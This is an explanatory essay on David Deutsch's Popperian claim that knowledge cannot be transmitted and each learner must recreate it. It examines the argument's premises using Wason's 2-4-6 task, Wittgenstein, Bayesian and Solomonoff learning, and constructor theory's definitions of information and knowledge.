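# Can knowledge be transmitted, or must each learner recreate it? David Deutsch's argument

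## What does it mean that knowledge cannot be poured into a mind?

David Deutsch, the University of Oxford physicist who founded the field of quantum computation, also writes on the philosophy of knowledge. He thinks that knowledge never passes from one mind to another, although people commonly say that teachers impart it, pupils absorb it and parents pass it on. In an interview that Naval (2024) published as *The Deutsch Files III*, he said, "Learning has to be a creative act in the mind of the recipient." He added that this is true of all learning, by adults as well as children. Parents who object to school, he said, mostly want to pour better material into their children, whereas he would give children access to whatever they want to pour into themselves. He then corrected himself, saying that "pouring is the wrong metaphor because they create it internally."

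Deutsch took the core of this idea from Karl Popper (1902–1994), the Austrian-born philosopher who argued that scientific theories are guesses, which tests can refute but never prove. Popper's doctorate was in psychology, and he meant his account of science to cover learning in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Karl Popper* lists the biologist Peter Medawar, the neurophysiologist John Eccles and the cosmologist Hermann Bondi among the scientists who acknowledged a debt to him.

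### The bucket and the searchlight

Popper called the opposing view the bucket theory of the mind. He set it out in "The Bucket and the Searchlight", the appendix to his book *Objective Knowledge* (1972). The historical study *Popper's Theory of the Searchlight* traces the text to a piece he published in German in 1949. According to the bucket theory, the mind starts out empty, and knowledge consists of perceptions that come in through the senses and accumulate, either as they arrived or after some sorting. On this view, mistakes come from the mind interfering with its perceptions, so a good observer adds as little as possible. Popper counted even Immanuel Kant's view as a version of this theory. Kant thought that the mind works on what it receives, somewhat as a stomach works on food, but that it must still receive the raw material first.

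Popper argued that a question or an expectation comes before observation and selects what a person will notice, as a searchlight picks out one patch of a dark field. Taking Children Seriously's *Karl Popper on the growth of knowledge* (1996) reprints a passage from his books in which he demonstrates this to an audience. He asked his listeners to observe, here and now, and waited. He expected some of them to feel a strong urge to ask what he wanted them to observe.

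Or take two neighbours looking at the same evening sky. One wants to hang out washing and notices a bank of cloud in the west. The other is waiting for the swifts to return and notices that there are none. Their absence is an observation too, but only someone looking for swifts would make it, and it is hard to say how it could have come in through the eyes.

If every observation needs a question, where does the first question come from? Popper answered that animals and people are born with expectations, which may be quite unreliable. When an expectation is disappointed, the creature has its first problem, and all its later knowledge consists of corrections to what it had before.

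Popper was criticizing a theory of the senses. He wrote very little about teaching, and Deutsch applied the idea to it, according to an editorial note by Sarah Fitz-Claridge on a 1995 post from Taking Children Seriously, a movement against coercion in child-rearing whose outlook Deutsch shares. In the post, Steven Graham called traditional education a "massive, standardized, bucket-stuffing operation", in which the teacher, rather than the senses, fills the bucket.

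Someone could accept everything Popper wrote about observation and still think that speech carries knowledge from one person to another. Unlike the sky, a teacher can have a theory of the weather, want the pupil to have it too, and choose words to convey it. Deutsch therefore needs separate reasons to rule out transmission by speech, and his premises concern how little any words or actions determine about the idea behind them.

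### Conjecture, criticism and creativity

Popper argued that knowledge comes from conjecture and criticism rather than flowing into the mind. A person guesses at the answer to a problem, then looks for what is wrong with the guess. In passages that Taking Children Seriously collected, he explained that at first we hardly know what our problem is, so we cannot expect to solve it. We produce a bad solution anyway and criticise it. We come to understand the difficulty by finding out why the obvious answers fail, and after enough failures we know what sort of guess would miss the point and what any serious attempt would have to achieve. The next guess has a better chance, though it too will usually fail somewhere and raise a new problem.

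Popper thought people learn by trial and error outside science too. He distinguished three senses of "to learn" (to discover, to imitate and to make something habitual) and counted all three as forms of discovery by trial and error. In his view, even drilling a habit involves a little discovery, although it looks like mere repetition.

Popper used a comparison from biology to explain why teaching looks like transmission. Jean-Baptiste Lamarck supposed that the environment shapes an organism directly and that the organism passes the improvement on to its offspring. In Darwin's theory, variants arise independently of the environment, which then eliminates most of them. The survivors fit their surroundings so well that the surroundings seem to have shaped them, which is why Popper could write that Darwinism "simulates Lamarckism". Similarly, at the end of a good lesson the pupil has an idea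 that the teacher had at the start, so the idea seems to have moved from one to the other. On Popper's account, the pupil produced candidate ideas and the lesson eliminated the bad ones. Both accounts predict the same result, so observing successful teaching cannot decide between them.

Deutsch's large addition to Popper was an emphasis on explanation, which he regards as the purpose of science. In another conversation with Naval, he said that Popper had not concentrated on it enough. An explanation is an account of why something is so, rather than a rule for predicting it. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), as excerpted by Eliason, Deutsch judges an explanation by whether it is hard to vary while still accounting for what it is meant to explain. If someone can change the details freely and the explanation still works as well as before, those details explained nothing.

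Deutsch uses the word "creative" more broadly than everyday speech, which reserves it for people like composers and inventors. In his sense, a person is creative whenever they produce an idea that they did not have before, as a child does when learning to count. His 2019 essay *Beyond Reward and Punishment* gives the example of a prehistoric novice watching an elder make fire. The elder cuts a groove in a piece of wood, gathers dry kindling and puts it in the groove. To imitate this, the novice has to guess what each action is for. Fire-making may have been thousands of years old by then, but the guess was new to the novice, and that is the sense of "new" used throughout this debate. Deutsch also doesn't think creativity is a gift that only some people have. In a 2011 radio interview with KERA, he called it a disservice to attribute intellectual success to anything innate, and said that abilities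 are themselves knowledge, which people learn.

Deutsch told Naval that creativity does mix old ideas, but that it isn't just mixing. If every idea were only a recombination of earlier ones, everything in a skyscraper would already have been there when our ancestors were banging rocks together. Evolution likewise needs selection as well as variation, and the pterodactyl's ability to fly did not exist in its ancestors before it evolved.

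Deutsch cannot explain how creativity works. He said in the same interview that he could probably write a program for a thinking machine on the computer he already owns, if he knew how. He gives a rule of thumb in *The Beginning of Infinity*, "if you can't program it, you haven't understood it", and by that rule nobody yet understands creativity, including him. His claim about learning could still be true, but it rests on a process that we can recognise by its products and cannot yet explain.

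### Three readings of the claim

The claim that learners must recreate what they learn can mean several things, some much stronger than others. Suppose an eight-year-old asks why the Moon changes shape. The teacher answers that the Sun always lights one half of the Moon, and we see more or less of the lit half as the Moon goes round the Earth. A week later the child can explain this to a friend.

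On the weak reading, the child had to interpret what the teacher said, turning the sounds into words and "the lit half" into a thought about half of a ball. This is surely true, and hardly anyone denies it. A bucket theorist of Kant's sort could agree, because the explanation might still have come from outside, and the child only had to decode it. If Deutsch meant only this, he would not object to ordinary schooling.

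On the middle reading, the child had to guess the explanation and correct the guess. A common first guess is that the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon. The teacher's sentence does not rule this out, because the child takes the unlit part to be the part in shadow. The guess fails when the child notices a crescent Moon in the afternoon while the Sun is also above the horizon, since the Earth cannot then be between them. The child now needs another idea, which a lamp and an orange may help to suggest. The teacher's words and props narrowed the possibilities, but the child came up with the explanation that survived.

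The strong reading adds that the child did this by the same creative process as whoever first worked out the phases of the Moon, though with far better clues and in only an afternoon. Someone who accepts only the middle reading can doubt this. Perhaps working out what a teacher means is a modest skill of picking the most likely of a few ideas the child already has, while original discovery takes something more. A supporter of the strong reading has to say that no such modest skill would be enough to understand the teacher.

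Deutsch has not always made this claim equally strongly. His 1994 essay *The Evolution of Culture* (Deutsch, 2023) fits the middle reading. In it, he observed that we have no access to the physical form that ideas take in other people's brains, so we must work ideas out for ourselves, using their behaviour "as a clue". He also wrote that few of the ideas in a brain are direct imitations of outside ideas, which seems to allow that some are.

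By 2011 Deutsch no longer made this allowance. In the chapter of *The Beginning of Infinity* on the evolution of creativity, as Eliason excerpts it, he argues that people originally used creativity to acquire existing knowledge, not to create new knowledge, but that "the mechanism to do both things is identical". In the 2019 essay, he likewise writes that people learn one another's behaviour and language through creative conjecture and criticism, the same processes that create all new knowledge. He extends this to any thinking being, biological or artificial. Bayesian updating, the rule for shifting one's confidence among rival hypotheses as evidence comes in, cannot be enough for learning from others, he says, because it only chooses among existing guesses or fine-tunes them, and the learner needs new ones.

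So Deutsch is committed to the strong reading, and the word "always" in the 2024 interview fits that. This reading is also the most open to counterexamples. A person who memorises a telephone number has learned something, but it is hard to see this as the same process that gave us our explanation of the phases of the Moon. Deutsch could borrow Popper's reply that even habit contains a little discovery, but then the claim that the process is the same would be true only because of that very small amount of discovery. A footnote in the 2019 essay makes one exception, for inborn mechanisms that can copy simple behaviour without understanding, though only within narrow limits of complexity. The strong claim seems most plausible for explanations, which are what he mainly cares about.

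Evidence for one reading can easily be mistaken for evidence for another. If a pupil mishears or misunderstands a lesson, that is evidence that learners interpret what they are taught, which everyone already believed. It is not yet evidence that they reach the explanation by guessing, and still less that they do so in the way Newton did.

### What Deutsch does not deny

In Deutsch's account, a teacher supplies clues and criticism to someone who already has a question. He summed up his approach to children to Naval as "coercion off, not interaction off", and described the adult's part as continual work, thinking about what children might like, want to know, or want to be warned about. He told the story of Hugh Everett, who wrote to Einstein at the age of twelve and got a very nice letter back, and who later originated the many-worlds interpretation of quantum theory. Deutsch remarked that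 a learner needs Einstein only on meeting a problem that suits Einstein, which is not often. His objections to compulsory schooling come from the same view of learning, though one can accept that view without them.

Deutsch accepts that books hold knowledge. Popper (1968) distinguished subjective knowledge, which is a state of somebody's mind, from objective knowledge, which consists of problems, theories and arguments, and he complained that philosophers from Locke to Russell had studied only the subjective kind. Deutsch follows him and defines knowledge in physical terms that don't require a knower, so a printed explanation of the Moon's phases is knowledge even while the book is shut. But he thinks a reader cannot acquire that knowledge from the page without recreating it.

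Deutsch expects learners to converge on the things that matter, because a good explanation is hard to vary. He grants that some differences remain, since no two people speak quite the same English and every physicist has a slightly different conception of what a manifold (a kind of mathematical space) is. But in a passage Eliason excerpts, he says that learners who criticise their first guesses, with help from books, teachers and colleagues, will arrive at the same theory as its originator, since both were looking for an explanation that works. The two children's theories of the Moon are not equally good, because the afternoon crescent contradicts the shadow theory.

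Here Deutsch disagrees with much of what educators call constructivism, although it also starts from the idea that learners build their own knowledge. Jean Piaget described how children assimilate experience to their existing mental schemes and revise the schemes that fail, and Popper could have accepted much of this. Ernst von Glasersfeld's radical constructivism goes further by treating knowledge as whatever proves viable in organising a person's experience, with no claim to match a world beyond it. The abstract to *Objective Knowledge* (Popper, 1972) calls Popper "a realist and fallibilist", and Deutsch is one too. Both hold that the world is a certain way whatever we believe, and that although any of our guesses about it may be mistaken, some are nearer the truth than others.

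## How does Deutsch's argument run, and where can it be resisted?

Deutsch doesn't number the steps of his argument, but it divides naturally into five:

1. People cannot read the physical form that ideas take in other people's brains, and different brains probably encode the same idea differently.
2. So only behaviour passes between people. Behaviour here includes speech and whatever it leaves behind, such as writing.
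3. Behaviour is ambiguous: any finite set of actions or words fits unlimitedly many ideas that could have caused it.
4. So a learner has to guess the idea behind the behaviour and correct the guess.
5. Guessing an idea that one lacks is the process by which people make discoveries.

Deutsch's 1994 essay on culture contains the points about brains, behaviour and guessing. In chapter 16 of *The Beginning of Infinity* he added a defence of premise 3 and introduced premise 5. The first four premises imply the middle reading of his claim, and adding the fifth implies the strong reading.

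Deutsch defends premise 3 by adapting a demonstration in which Popper told an audience to observe. Suppose Popper had told them to imitate him instead. They could push him aside and stand at the podium, face the back wall as he was, or put on an Austrian accent. They could also do nothing and try the same demonstration on their own students years later. Each of these is a way of imitating Popper, so the audience needs a theory of what he is trying to do in order to pick one.

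### Guessing a rule from 2, 4, 6

A psychology experiment illustrates all five steps on a small scale. In *Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task* (1960), Peter Wason gave 29 intelligent young adults the numbers 2, 4, 6 and told them that the triple fit a simple rule. They had to find the rule by proposing other triples, and to write down their reason for each. The experimenter told them each time whether the triple fit. When they felt highly confident, they announced a rule, and if it was wrong they could continue. The rule was that the three numbers increase.

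The participant can't directly observe the rule the experimenter has in mind (premise 1). He gives her only one triple and a series of yes-or-no answers (premise 2). The triple fits "even numbers going up by two", "numbers going up by two", "the middle number is the average of the others", "the numbers add up to twelve" and "any three numbers". It also fits "increasing numbers, unless the first is above a million", and there is no limit to how many such rules she could write (premise 3).

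So she guesses (premise 4). Say she starts with "going up by two" and tries 8-10-12, then 1-3-5. Both get a yes. She announces her rule and learns that it's wrong. Now she tries 5-10-15, gets another yes, and moves to "equal gaps". Then she tries 1-2-9, which should get a no if the gaps must be equal, but it gets a yes. That answer refutes "equal gaps" without supplying a replacement, so she has to think of "increasing" herself. She can then check it with 6-4-2, which gets a no. According to premise 5, a scientist whose theory has failed a test is in the same position, and also has to guess a new theory and test it.

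Only six of Wason's 29 participants announced the right rule on their first attempt. Thirteen announced one wrong rule, nine announced two or more, and one never reached a conclusion. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which tests language models on the same kind of task, reports that 21 eventually found the right rule. The participants started from the same triple with the same goal but formed different ideas, as we would expect from premise 3.

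Wason had designed the task so that looking only for confirmation would mislead people. Many rules that are more obvious than the right one entail it. For example, every triple that goes up by two also increases, so someone who believes "going up by two" and tries only examples of it will always be told yes. Trying examples is still a sensible method in general. *Failing to Falsify* notes a later refinement of Wason's study, according to which such a test can refute a guess when the hidden rule is narrower than the guess. If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two", 1-3-5 would have got a no.

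### Why more instructions don't settle the matter

If the experimenter had said "the numbers increase", nearly everyone would have understood him. Speech removes much of the ambiguity, but the learner still has to interpret the word "increase" correctly, and any further explanation would consist of more words to interpret.

Ludwig Wittgenstein made this point in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) with a pupil who learns to continue a series by adding two. The pupil does well up to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher protests, he answers that he is going on in the same way. He had understood the instruction roughly as we would understand "add two up to 1000, four up to 2000, six up to 3000", and every example he had seen fitted that rule. The teacher can say "always add the same amount", but the pupil may understand "the same" in an equally odd way.

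Lewis Carroll had found a similar regress in logic. In "What the Tortoise Said to Achilles" (1895), the Tortoise accepts that things equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and that two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing, but he doesn't conclude that the two sides are equal to each other. Achilles says that if the two premises are true, the conclusion must be. The Tortoise accepts this too, as a third premise, then asks why he should draw the conclusion from the three. That calls for a fourth premise, and so on without end. Reasoners still have to draw the conclusion at some point, however many premises they accept.

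Both stories show that instructions work only on someone who already has a way of responding to them, but not that the learner acquired it by guessing. It could be inborn, as Deutsch thinks it is in parrots and apes, or it could come from training, the explanation Wittgenstein favoured. He held that there must be a way of grasping a rule that isn't an interpretation of it, and that people show this grasp by applying the rule as their community does. So Deutsch can use Wittgenstein's example of the pupil, but Wittgenstein's conclusion is an objection to premise 4.

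### Instruction and selection

Popper found further support in immunology for his comparison of learning with Darwinian evolution. In the 1940s most immunologists believed that the body shapes an antibody around a foreign substance, using it as a mould. In 1955 the Danish immunologist Niels Jerne proposed that the body makes an enormous variety of antibodies beforehand. A foreign substance happens to fit a few of them, and the body then makes more of those. On Jerne's theory, the environment selects from antibodies the body has already produced instead of instructing the body how to make them.

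In a 1967 paper, "Antibodies and Learning", Jerne asked whether the brain might work by selection too. He observed that biologists had tended to explain apparent learning first by instruction and later by selection. Bacteria, for example, seemed to learn to resist the viruses that attack them, until Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that resistant mutants existed before the virus arrived. In a 1973 lecture, Popper applied the same contrast to genes, animal behaviour and science, and said that none of them involves instruction from outside. Deutsch quotes the passage and remarks that Popper could have written the same thing about memes.

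Popper's appeal to a series of past cases is odd, since he denied that past cases support general conclusions. Jerne's model also fits Deutsch's argument less well than it seems to. If the right antibody is already there when the invader arrives, then by analogy the right idea is already in the pupil's head when the lesson begins. Jerne accepted this, and compared it with Socrates' doctrine that learning is being reminded of what one already knows. Deutsch, however, thinks that choosing among existing ideas isn't enough to explain learning. Later findings in immunology fit his view better. After the first round of selection, the successful cells mutate their antibody genes at a very high rate, and the body selects again among the results. Within weeks it has antibodies that it didn't have at the start, which looks much more like conjecture and criticism.

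Popper's rule of "no instruction from without" can't be true of everything, because saving a file to a hard disk instructs it from outside. The rule applies to things that nobody can write to directly.

### Could anyone write directly to a mind?

Premise 1, that nobody can write directly to a human brain, is a fact about human bodies at present. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, Deutsch writes that we lack the hardware to download ideas from one brain to another. In the interview that Patel published as *David Deutsch*, he guessed that someone could transfer the program of a human mind into an ape's brain through intricate changes to its neurons. He thought this would be highly immoral, because it would deliberately create a person inside deficient hardware. But that person would have a great deal of knowledge without having guessed any of it. Deutsch also told Naval that he expects people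 to be able to copy an artificial mind exactly, and the copy would likewise have knowledge it had not guessed.

The argument depends little on the remark about different codes. If all brains used the same code, people still couldn't read one another's brains, and a pupil would still have only the teacher's behaviour to go on. The code would matter only if somebody tried the surgery.

Given premise 1, premise 2 is hard to dispute. It is also fairly harmless until the argument introduces ambiguity. Two telegraph operators exchange only clicks, and the message gets through because both know the code. Premise 2 can also mislead by drawing attention to what passes between people and away from what they already share. A teacher who explains the Moon's phases with a lamp and an orange doesn't have to describe the light, because the child can see which side is lit, with much the same eyes and expectations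 as the teacher.

### How much ambiguity is left?

Premise 3 is logically sound, and David Wolpert proved something close to it in his 1996 no-free-lunch results, which concern learners that predict cases they haven't yet seen. Suppose a participant has not tried three triples: 3-5-7, 1-2-9 and 6-4-2. Each either fits the hidden rule or doesn't, so there are eight possible patterns of answers, and knowing that 2-4-6 fits the rule eliminates none of them. If she predicts yes, yes, no, then across all eight patterns she makes 24 predictions and gets 12 right. Someone who predicts no, no, yes also gets 12 right, and so does someone who always says yes. If every possibility counts equally, no way of learning from the evidence predicts unseen cases better than any other.

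People do learn, so they must treat some possibilities as likelier than others before they see the evidence. This fits Popper's view that expectations come before observations. But Deutsch's critics can also use it, because if teacher and pupil share the same biases, most of the unlimited readings never arise. That would explain why nobody at Popper's lectures turned to face the back wall.

Deutsch discusses that case and says people are capable of thinking of the back wall, but reject it because it is a bad explanation of what the lecturer is doing and a bad idea by their own values. His critics would say that nobody thought of it, and few people could report having considered it. Deutsch allows that conjecture and criticism can both happen without words. That may be true, but it leaves him with a process that nobody can observe, and it is hard to see what would count against it.

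A teacher's choice of examples reduces the ambiguity further. Suppose the numbers run only from 1 to 10, and a participant assumes that the experimenter picked 2-4-6 at random from the triples that fit his rule. There are 120 increasing triples in that range, but only six that go up by two. So the chance of seeing 2-4-6 is 1 in 120 if the rule is "increasing" and 1 in 6 if it is "going up by two". The example favours the wrong rule by twenty to one. On this view, the participants' first guess was a good inference, given that they thought the experimenter was trying to help. Wason wasn't, whereas a teacher who wanted them to find the rule would have offered 1-2-9 and 3-50-51. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), which tests twelve language models on games of this type, also reports low success rates when the rule is more general than the first example suggests. The 2-4-6 task therefore illustrates premise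 3 fairly well, but it is a rather poor model of teaching.

Shared biases can't explain everything children learn, though. Many laws refer to what is "reasonable", and Deutsch points out that nobody can define the word well enough for someone from another culture to judge a criminal case by it. Children who grow up in the culture still learn it well enough for the courts to function. An inborn bias could hardly contain the English legal sense of "reasonable", so children have to learn it from a limited number of uses that don't define it.

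### Does a learner choose ideas or make them?

Someone who accepts the ambiguity can still doubt that learners deal with it by guessing. The main rival account is Bayesian. A learner starts with several hypotheses and a prior for each, the probability she gives it before seeing the evidence. When evidence arrives, she multiplies each prior by how probable that hypothesis made the evidence, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. If the participant is weighing "going up by two" against "equal gaps", a yes to 5-10-15 lowers the first's probability to zero and raises the second's to one.

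Deutsch accepts the arithmetic. In a conversation that Walker published as *Against Bayesianism*, he said that if you find out your milkman was born in the same small village as you, you may conclude that he is stalking you unless you work out the conditional probabilities properly. But Deutsch rejects the idea that thinking consists of such updating. The yes to 1-2-9 rules out "equal gaps" as well, and if the participant had only those two hypotheses, the formula has none left to update and can't produce "increasing".

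A Bayesian can reply that the learner should have started with a longer list, and Ray Solomonoff showed in 1964 how to make it as long as possible. His ideal learner begins with every hypothesis that anyone could write as a computer program. A program that is L bits long gets a prior of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves the prior and simpler hypotheses start with higher probabilities. The learner drops the programs that contradict the data and predicts with the rest. Solomonoff later proved that if a computable process is producing the data, this learner's expected errors add up to a finite total, however long it goes on. The shorter the program for the true process, the lower the limit on that total. This learner has "increasing" on its list from the start, so it never needs to come up with a new hypothesis.

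Deutsch could reply, as he suggested to Walker, that when there are infinitely many possibilities, learning about one of them makes no progress through the whole set. That is true if we only count the possibilities, but if we give them prior probabilities of a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on, refuting the first eliminates half the total probability. Deutsch could then ask what justifies those priors, particularly as they depend on the choice of programming language. But the no-free-lunch results show that every successful learner, including one who proceeds by conjecture and criticism, has some bias that didn't come from the evidence.

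Deutsch gives a better answer in the 2019 essay. He agrees that the pursuit of understanding is a search through a space of ideas, but says the space is far too large to search exhaustively. There are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 bits, which is roughly the length of a twelve-letter word in ordinary computer text, and a machine that checked a billion of them a second would take some 40 trillion years to check them all. No machine can carry out Solomonoff's method exactly, either, because some programs run forever and no general procedure can identify them all. A real learner has to come up with a few promising candidates, and Solomonoff's theory doesn't explain how. Deutsch's objection therefore holds for any learner that could exist, though not for the ideal learner.

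The same essay adds that the search has no fixed objective, since people also invent and revise their standards for a good answer. *The Critical Rationalist View on Artificial Intelligence*, an essay by a follower of Popper and Deutsch, makes a related objection about Solomonoff's data, which is that somebody has to decide what to observe before there is any data. In the 2-4-6 task, Wason had already decided that the triples and the answers mattered and that the experimenter's tone of voice didn't. A Bayesian can feed the learner everything, including tone of voice, but this makes an already impossible search even longer.

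Some Bayesians have moved towards Deutsch's side. Tomer Ullman, Noah Goodman and Joshua Tenenbaum (2012) modelled children's theory learning as a search in which the learner makes a random change to its current theory, compares the result with the evidence, and keeps or discards the change. This resembles Popper's process of conjecture and refutation. The remaining disagreement is over whether random changes within a fixed mental language could ever produce a really new explanation. Deutsch thinks creativity takes more than this, but he also says nobody yet knows how creativity works, so he has little basis for ruling it out.

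He also has an objection of a different kind, which he takes from a proof that Popper and David Miller published in the 1980s. Suppose a participant gives "going up by two" a probability of 50 per cent, and thinks it 80 per cent likely that 8-10-12 will fit. It does fit, and her confidence in the rule rises to 62.5 per cent. Call the rule *h* and the evidence *e*. Popper and Miller split *h* into two claims that together amount to it: "*h* or *e*", which the evidence guarantees, and "*h* or not *e*", which they regarded as the part that goes beyond the evidence. The probability of the second part falls by

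(1 − P(*e*)) × (1 − P(*h* given *e*)),

which can never be negative. In the example it falls from 70 per cent to 62.5. Deutsch concludes that evidence never supports the part of a theory that goes beyond it. Critics reply that "*h* or not *e*" is a strange way to pick out that part. The claim that 20-22-24 will fit also goes beyond the evidence, and the participant can quite properly become more confident of it. Whoever is right, the proof concerns support for a guess that someone has already made, and so it can't tell us where a learner's guesses come from.

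Molnar (2021) defends Deutsch's account of knowledge in a master's thesis, *The Replicator Theory of Knowledge*, but considers the success of Bayesian models in cognitive science the main problem facing the account. As a compromise, Molnar suggests that the brain's hardware is Bayesian and that the ideas people get from their culture are something like software running on it. Bayesian updating would then have a real role, but most of what Deutsch wants to explain would happen in the software.

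Wittgenstein would say that a pupil adding two isn't weighing or guessing at hypotheses, because training has given her the habit of going on in a certain way. For counting this seems right, or at least Deutsch has no evidence against it. But he has a case that training can't easily explain, in which a lecturer keeps misspeaking in a way that changes the meaning and never notices. A good listener may still work out what he meant, while someone who had only picked up a habit from his words would reproduce the mistake. The good listener arrives at an idea that the words contradict, because it makes better sense of the rest of the lecture, and this is hard to describe without saying that she guessed.

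### Is following a hint a kind of discovery?

Deutsch supports premise 5 by arguing that a learner and a scientist face the same logical challenge. The scientist is trying to work out a law of nature, and the learner an idea in someone else's mind. Neither can observe the explanation they want, but both have evidence to test their guesses against.

He supports this with a puzzle about prehistory. The human capacity to innovate evolved quickly, yet before farming began about 12,000 years ago, noticeable improvements in tools came many thousands of years apart. In a typical generation, as Deutsch puts it in the 2019 essay, no one benefited from any progress. He concludes that inventiveness can't have spread because of the inventions it produced. In his view, people first used creativity to acquire existing knowledge, and it spread because those with more of it were better at acquiring that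 knowledge. If this is right, it explains why learners have creativity and why learning would use it. It doesn't follow that learning existing knowledge and creating new knowledge are the same process. Evolution could have produced a specialised talent for working out what other people mean, which later became part of a wider talent.

Astronomy shows how hints help a learner. Johannes Kepler spent years on the orbit of Mars and tried an egg-shaped curve before he arrived at the ellipse. A student today hears the word "ellipse" at the start and never considers an egg-shaped curve. She also knows that there is an answer, that it fits into a few sentences, and that her teacher wants her to get it. Kepler had none of these advantages. But they might only make the student's search easier, without making it a different kind of search.

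One way to decide is to ask whether a method that is good enough for the student could ever have worked for Kepler, given unlimited time. If a learner can only pick from a fixed stock of ideas, and the stock includes the ellipse, she will understand the teacher, and with enough time she could have found the orbit by herself. Without the ellipse, she will never find the orbit, and the teacher's hints can't help her pick an idea she doesn't have. So being taught and discovering differ in how much time and effort they take. The difference in kind is between ideas that the learner can already put together and ideas for which she lacks the concepts.

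Wason's participants were all on the easy side of that line, because they already knew what it is for numbers to increase and their difficulty was in thinking of it. Similarly, most of what people tell each other in a day consists of new arrangements of familiar concepts, which a listener can assemble without inventing anything. Deutsch has not shown that in these cases the listener needs what Kepler needed. A student meeting the idea of a field or a manifold for the first time may be on the other side of the line, with no stock of concepts to choose from, and premise 5 is much more plausible there.

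Solomonoff's learner is the hardest case for premise 4, but it fits premise 5, because it processes data the same way whether they come from a teacher or a telescope.

### What each objection leaves standing

| Objection | Weak reading: the learner interprets | Middle reading: the learner guesses and corrects | Strong reading: this is the process of discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone could in principle copy the contents of a mind directly | Survives for people as they are, fails for a mind that someone can copy | The same | The same |
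| Shared biases and helpful teachers rule out most readings | Survives | Survives, with fewer guesses to make | Survives only where the biases run out |
| Training can produce rule-following without interpretation | Survives only if a trained reaction counts as interpreting | Fails for simple rules, survives for explanations | Fails for simple rules |
| An ideal learner starts with every computable hypothesis | Survives | Fails for the ideal learner, survives for real ones | Its claim that learning and discovery are alike survives |
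| A hinted search can succeed by picking from familiar ideas | Survives | Survives if picking and checking count as guessing | Fails for familiar ideas, survives for new concepts |

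## If information can be copied, why not knowledge?

Deutsch's physics seems to contradict his account of learning. He and Chiara Marletto, a physicist at the University of Oxford, define information by the possibility of copying it, and he defines knowledge as a kind of information. People should therefore be able to copy knowledge, yet Deutsch denies that it ever passes from one mind to another.

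Both definitions belong to constructor theory, Deutsch's proposal to express the laws of physics as statements about which transformations are possible, which are impossible, and why. He calls a transformation possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something, called a constructor, could cause it and remain able to cause it again. Catalysts and factory robots are rough examples of constructors, since they change other things and can then do so again.

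### Information in two coins

An object carries information only if it could have been in a different state, as Deutsch and Marletto (2014), in *Constructor Theory of Information*, point out. A coin glued to the table with heads showing carries none. An ordinary coin can, and a second coin, lying heads up, can serve as the blank paper for a copy. Deutsch and Marletto's cloning task is

(*x*, *x*<sub>0</sub>) → (*x*, *x*),

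where *x* is whatever the first coin shows and *x*<sub>0</sub> is the blank state of the second. If the first coin shows heads, a device for this task leaves both coins alone. If it shows tails, the device turns the second coin over. Either way the first coin stays as it was and the second ends up matching it.

They also require that it be possible to rearrange the states among themselves in every way, which for a coin means turning heads into tails and tails into heads. Heads and tails meet both conditions, so they form an information variable, and the coin is an information medium. Its capacity is the logarithm of the number of states. One coin holds one bit, and three coins, with eight possible arrangements, hold three.

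Quantum theory allows pairs of states that fail the test. A device could swap them, but no device could copy them, because no measurement reliably tells them apart. In *Tests of constructor theory*, Marletto, Deutsch and Vedral (2026) therefore count two states of a quantum bit as information only if they are fully distinguishable. States that pass the test can be moved into any other medium with enough room, so the coin's heads or tails can become a voltage, then a mark in ink, and still be the same information.

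Copying information doesn't involve meaning. Deutsch and Marletto write that once transmission errors are gone, receiving a message only means "distinguishing it from all the other possible messages". In this sense, a telegraph clerk who takes down a message in a language he can't read has received it perfectly.

### Information that keeps itself in existence

In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) describes knowledge as information that, once it is physically embodied in a suitable environment, "tends to cause itself to remain so". His first example is DNA. An organism's genes cause the environment to turn raw materials into another such organism, and so preserve themselves rather than the mutated versions that keep arising.

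He also uses the legend of the ship of Theseus, which the Athenians preserved as a monument by replacing each plank as it decayed. To keep its shape from slowly changing, they would have needed a blueprint, perhaps on a scroll that somebody would have had to recopy. As the Athenians doing the work died, others replaced them. After enough generations, none of the original planks, scrolls or citizens were left, and only the information had lasted. Deutsch says that besides the ship's shape, which is fairly arbitrary, this information had to include ideas that made Athenians want to preserve the ship, pass on those same ideas and reject rival ones. He calls the information an abstract constructor because it caused changes and survived to cause them again.

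Neither example involves anyone understanding anything, which fits the objective sense of knowledge that Deutsch took from Popper. In *Epistemology Without a Knowing Subject*, Popper imagined logarithm tables that a computer calculates and prints. The tables are sent to libraries, but nobody ever looks at many of the figures. Popper held that each figure is objective knowledge all the same. For a book to contain objective knowledge, he thought, somebody must in principle be able to decipher it, even if that is a visitor from space who arrives after humans have died out.

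Popper argued for the importance of objective knowledge with two thought experiments. In both, people lose all their machines and tools, and all memory of how to make and use them. In the first, the libraries and people's capacity to learn from them survive, and civilisation recovers after much suffering. In the second, the libraries are gone too, and recovery takes many millennia. He could have added a third, in which the libraries survive but the capacity to learn from them does not. The books would still hold objective knowledge, but people would be no better off than in the second case. Popper doubted that listening or reading would be enough by itself. He opened the lecture by saying that he had "no illusions about what I can convey in a lecture".

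### Copying the recipe and building the cell

So the contradiction is only apparent. Someone who photocopies a page explaining the Moon's phases copies knowledge, in Deutsch's sense of the word, without guessing anything. But copying the page doesn't by itself enable anyone to explain the phases. A boy who memorizes it in a language he doesn't speak has a copy in his head, and he still can't use it to answer questions about the Moon.

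Cells make a similar division between copying and building. *Constructor Theory of Life* (Marletto, 2014) argues that nothing can reproduce itself accurately just by copying itself whole, unless the laws of physics already contain its design. A scanner that duplicated a bacterium piece by piece would have no way to distinguish features from faults, so errors would build up. A bacterium instead copies its DNA blindly, one small unit at a time, and then builds a new cell by following the instructions in the DNA. Errors in building that cell aren't passed on, because the next generation is also built from the DNA.

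The DNA does nothing without a cell to read it. As Molnar notes, computers now store the sequences of many genes, and a laboratory could turn them back into DNA even if the gene had died out. In 2010 researchers at the J. Craig Venter Institute did this with the entire genome of a bacterium. They assembled the DNA from a sequence on a computer and put it into a living cell of a related species, which then grew and divided as the species that the new genome specified. The sequence was already complete on the hard disk, but it had no such effect there, which is why the words "in a suitable environment" matter so much in Deutsch's definition.

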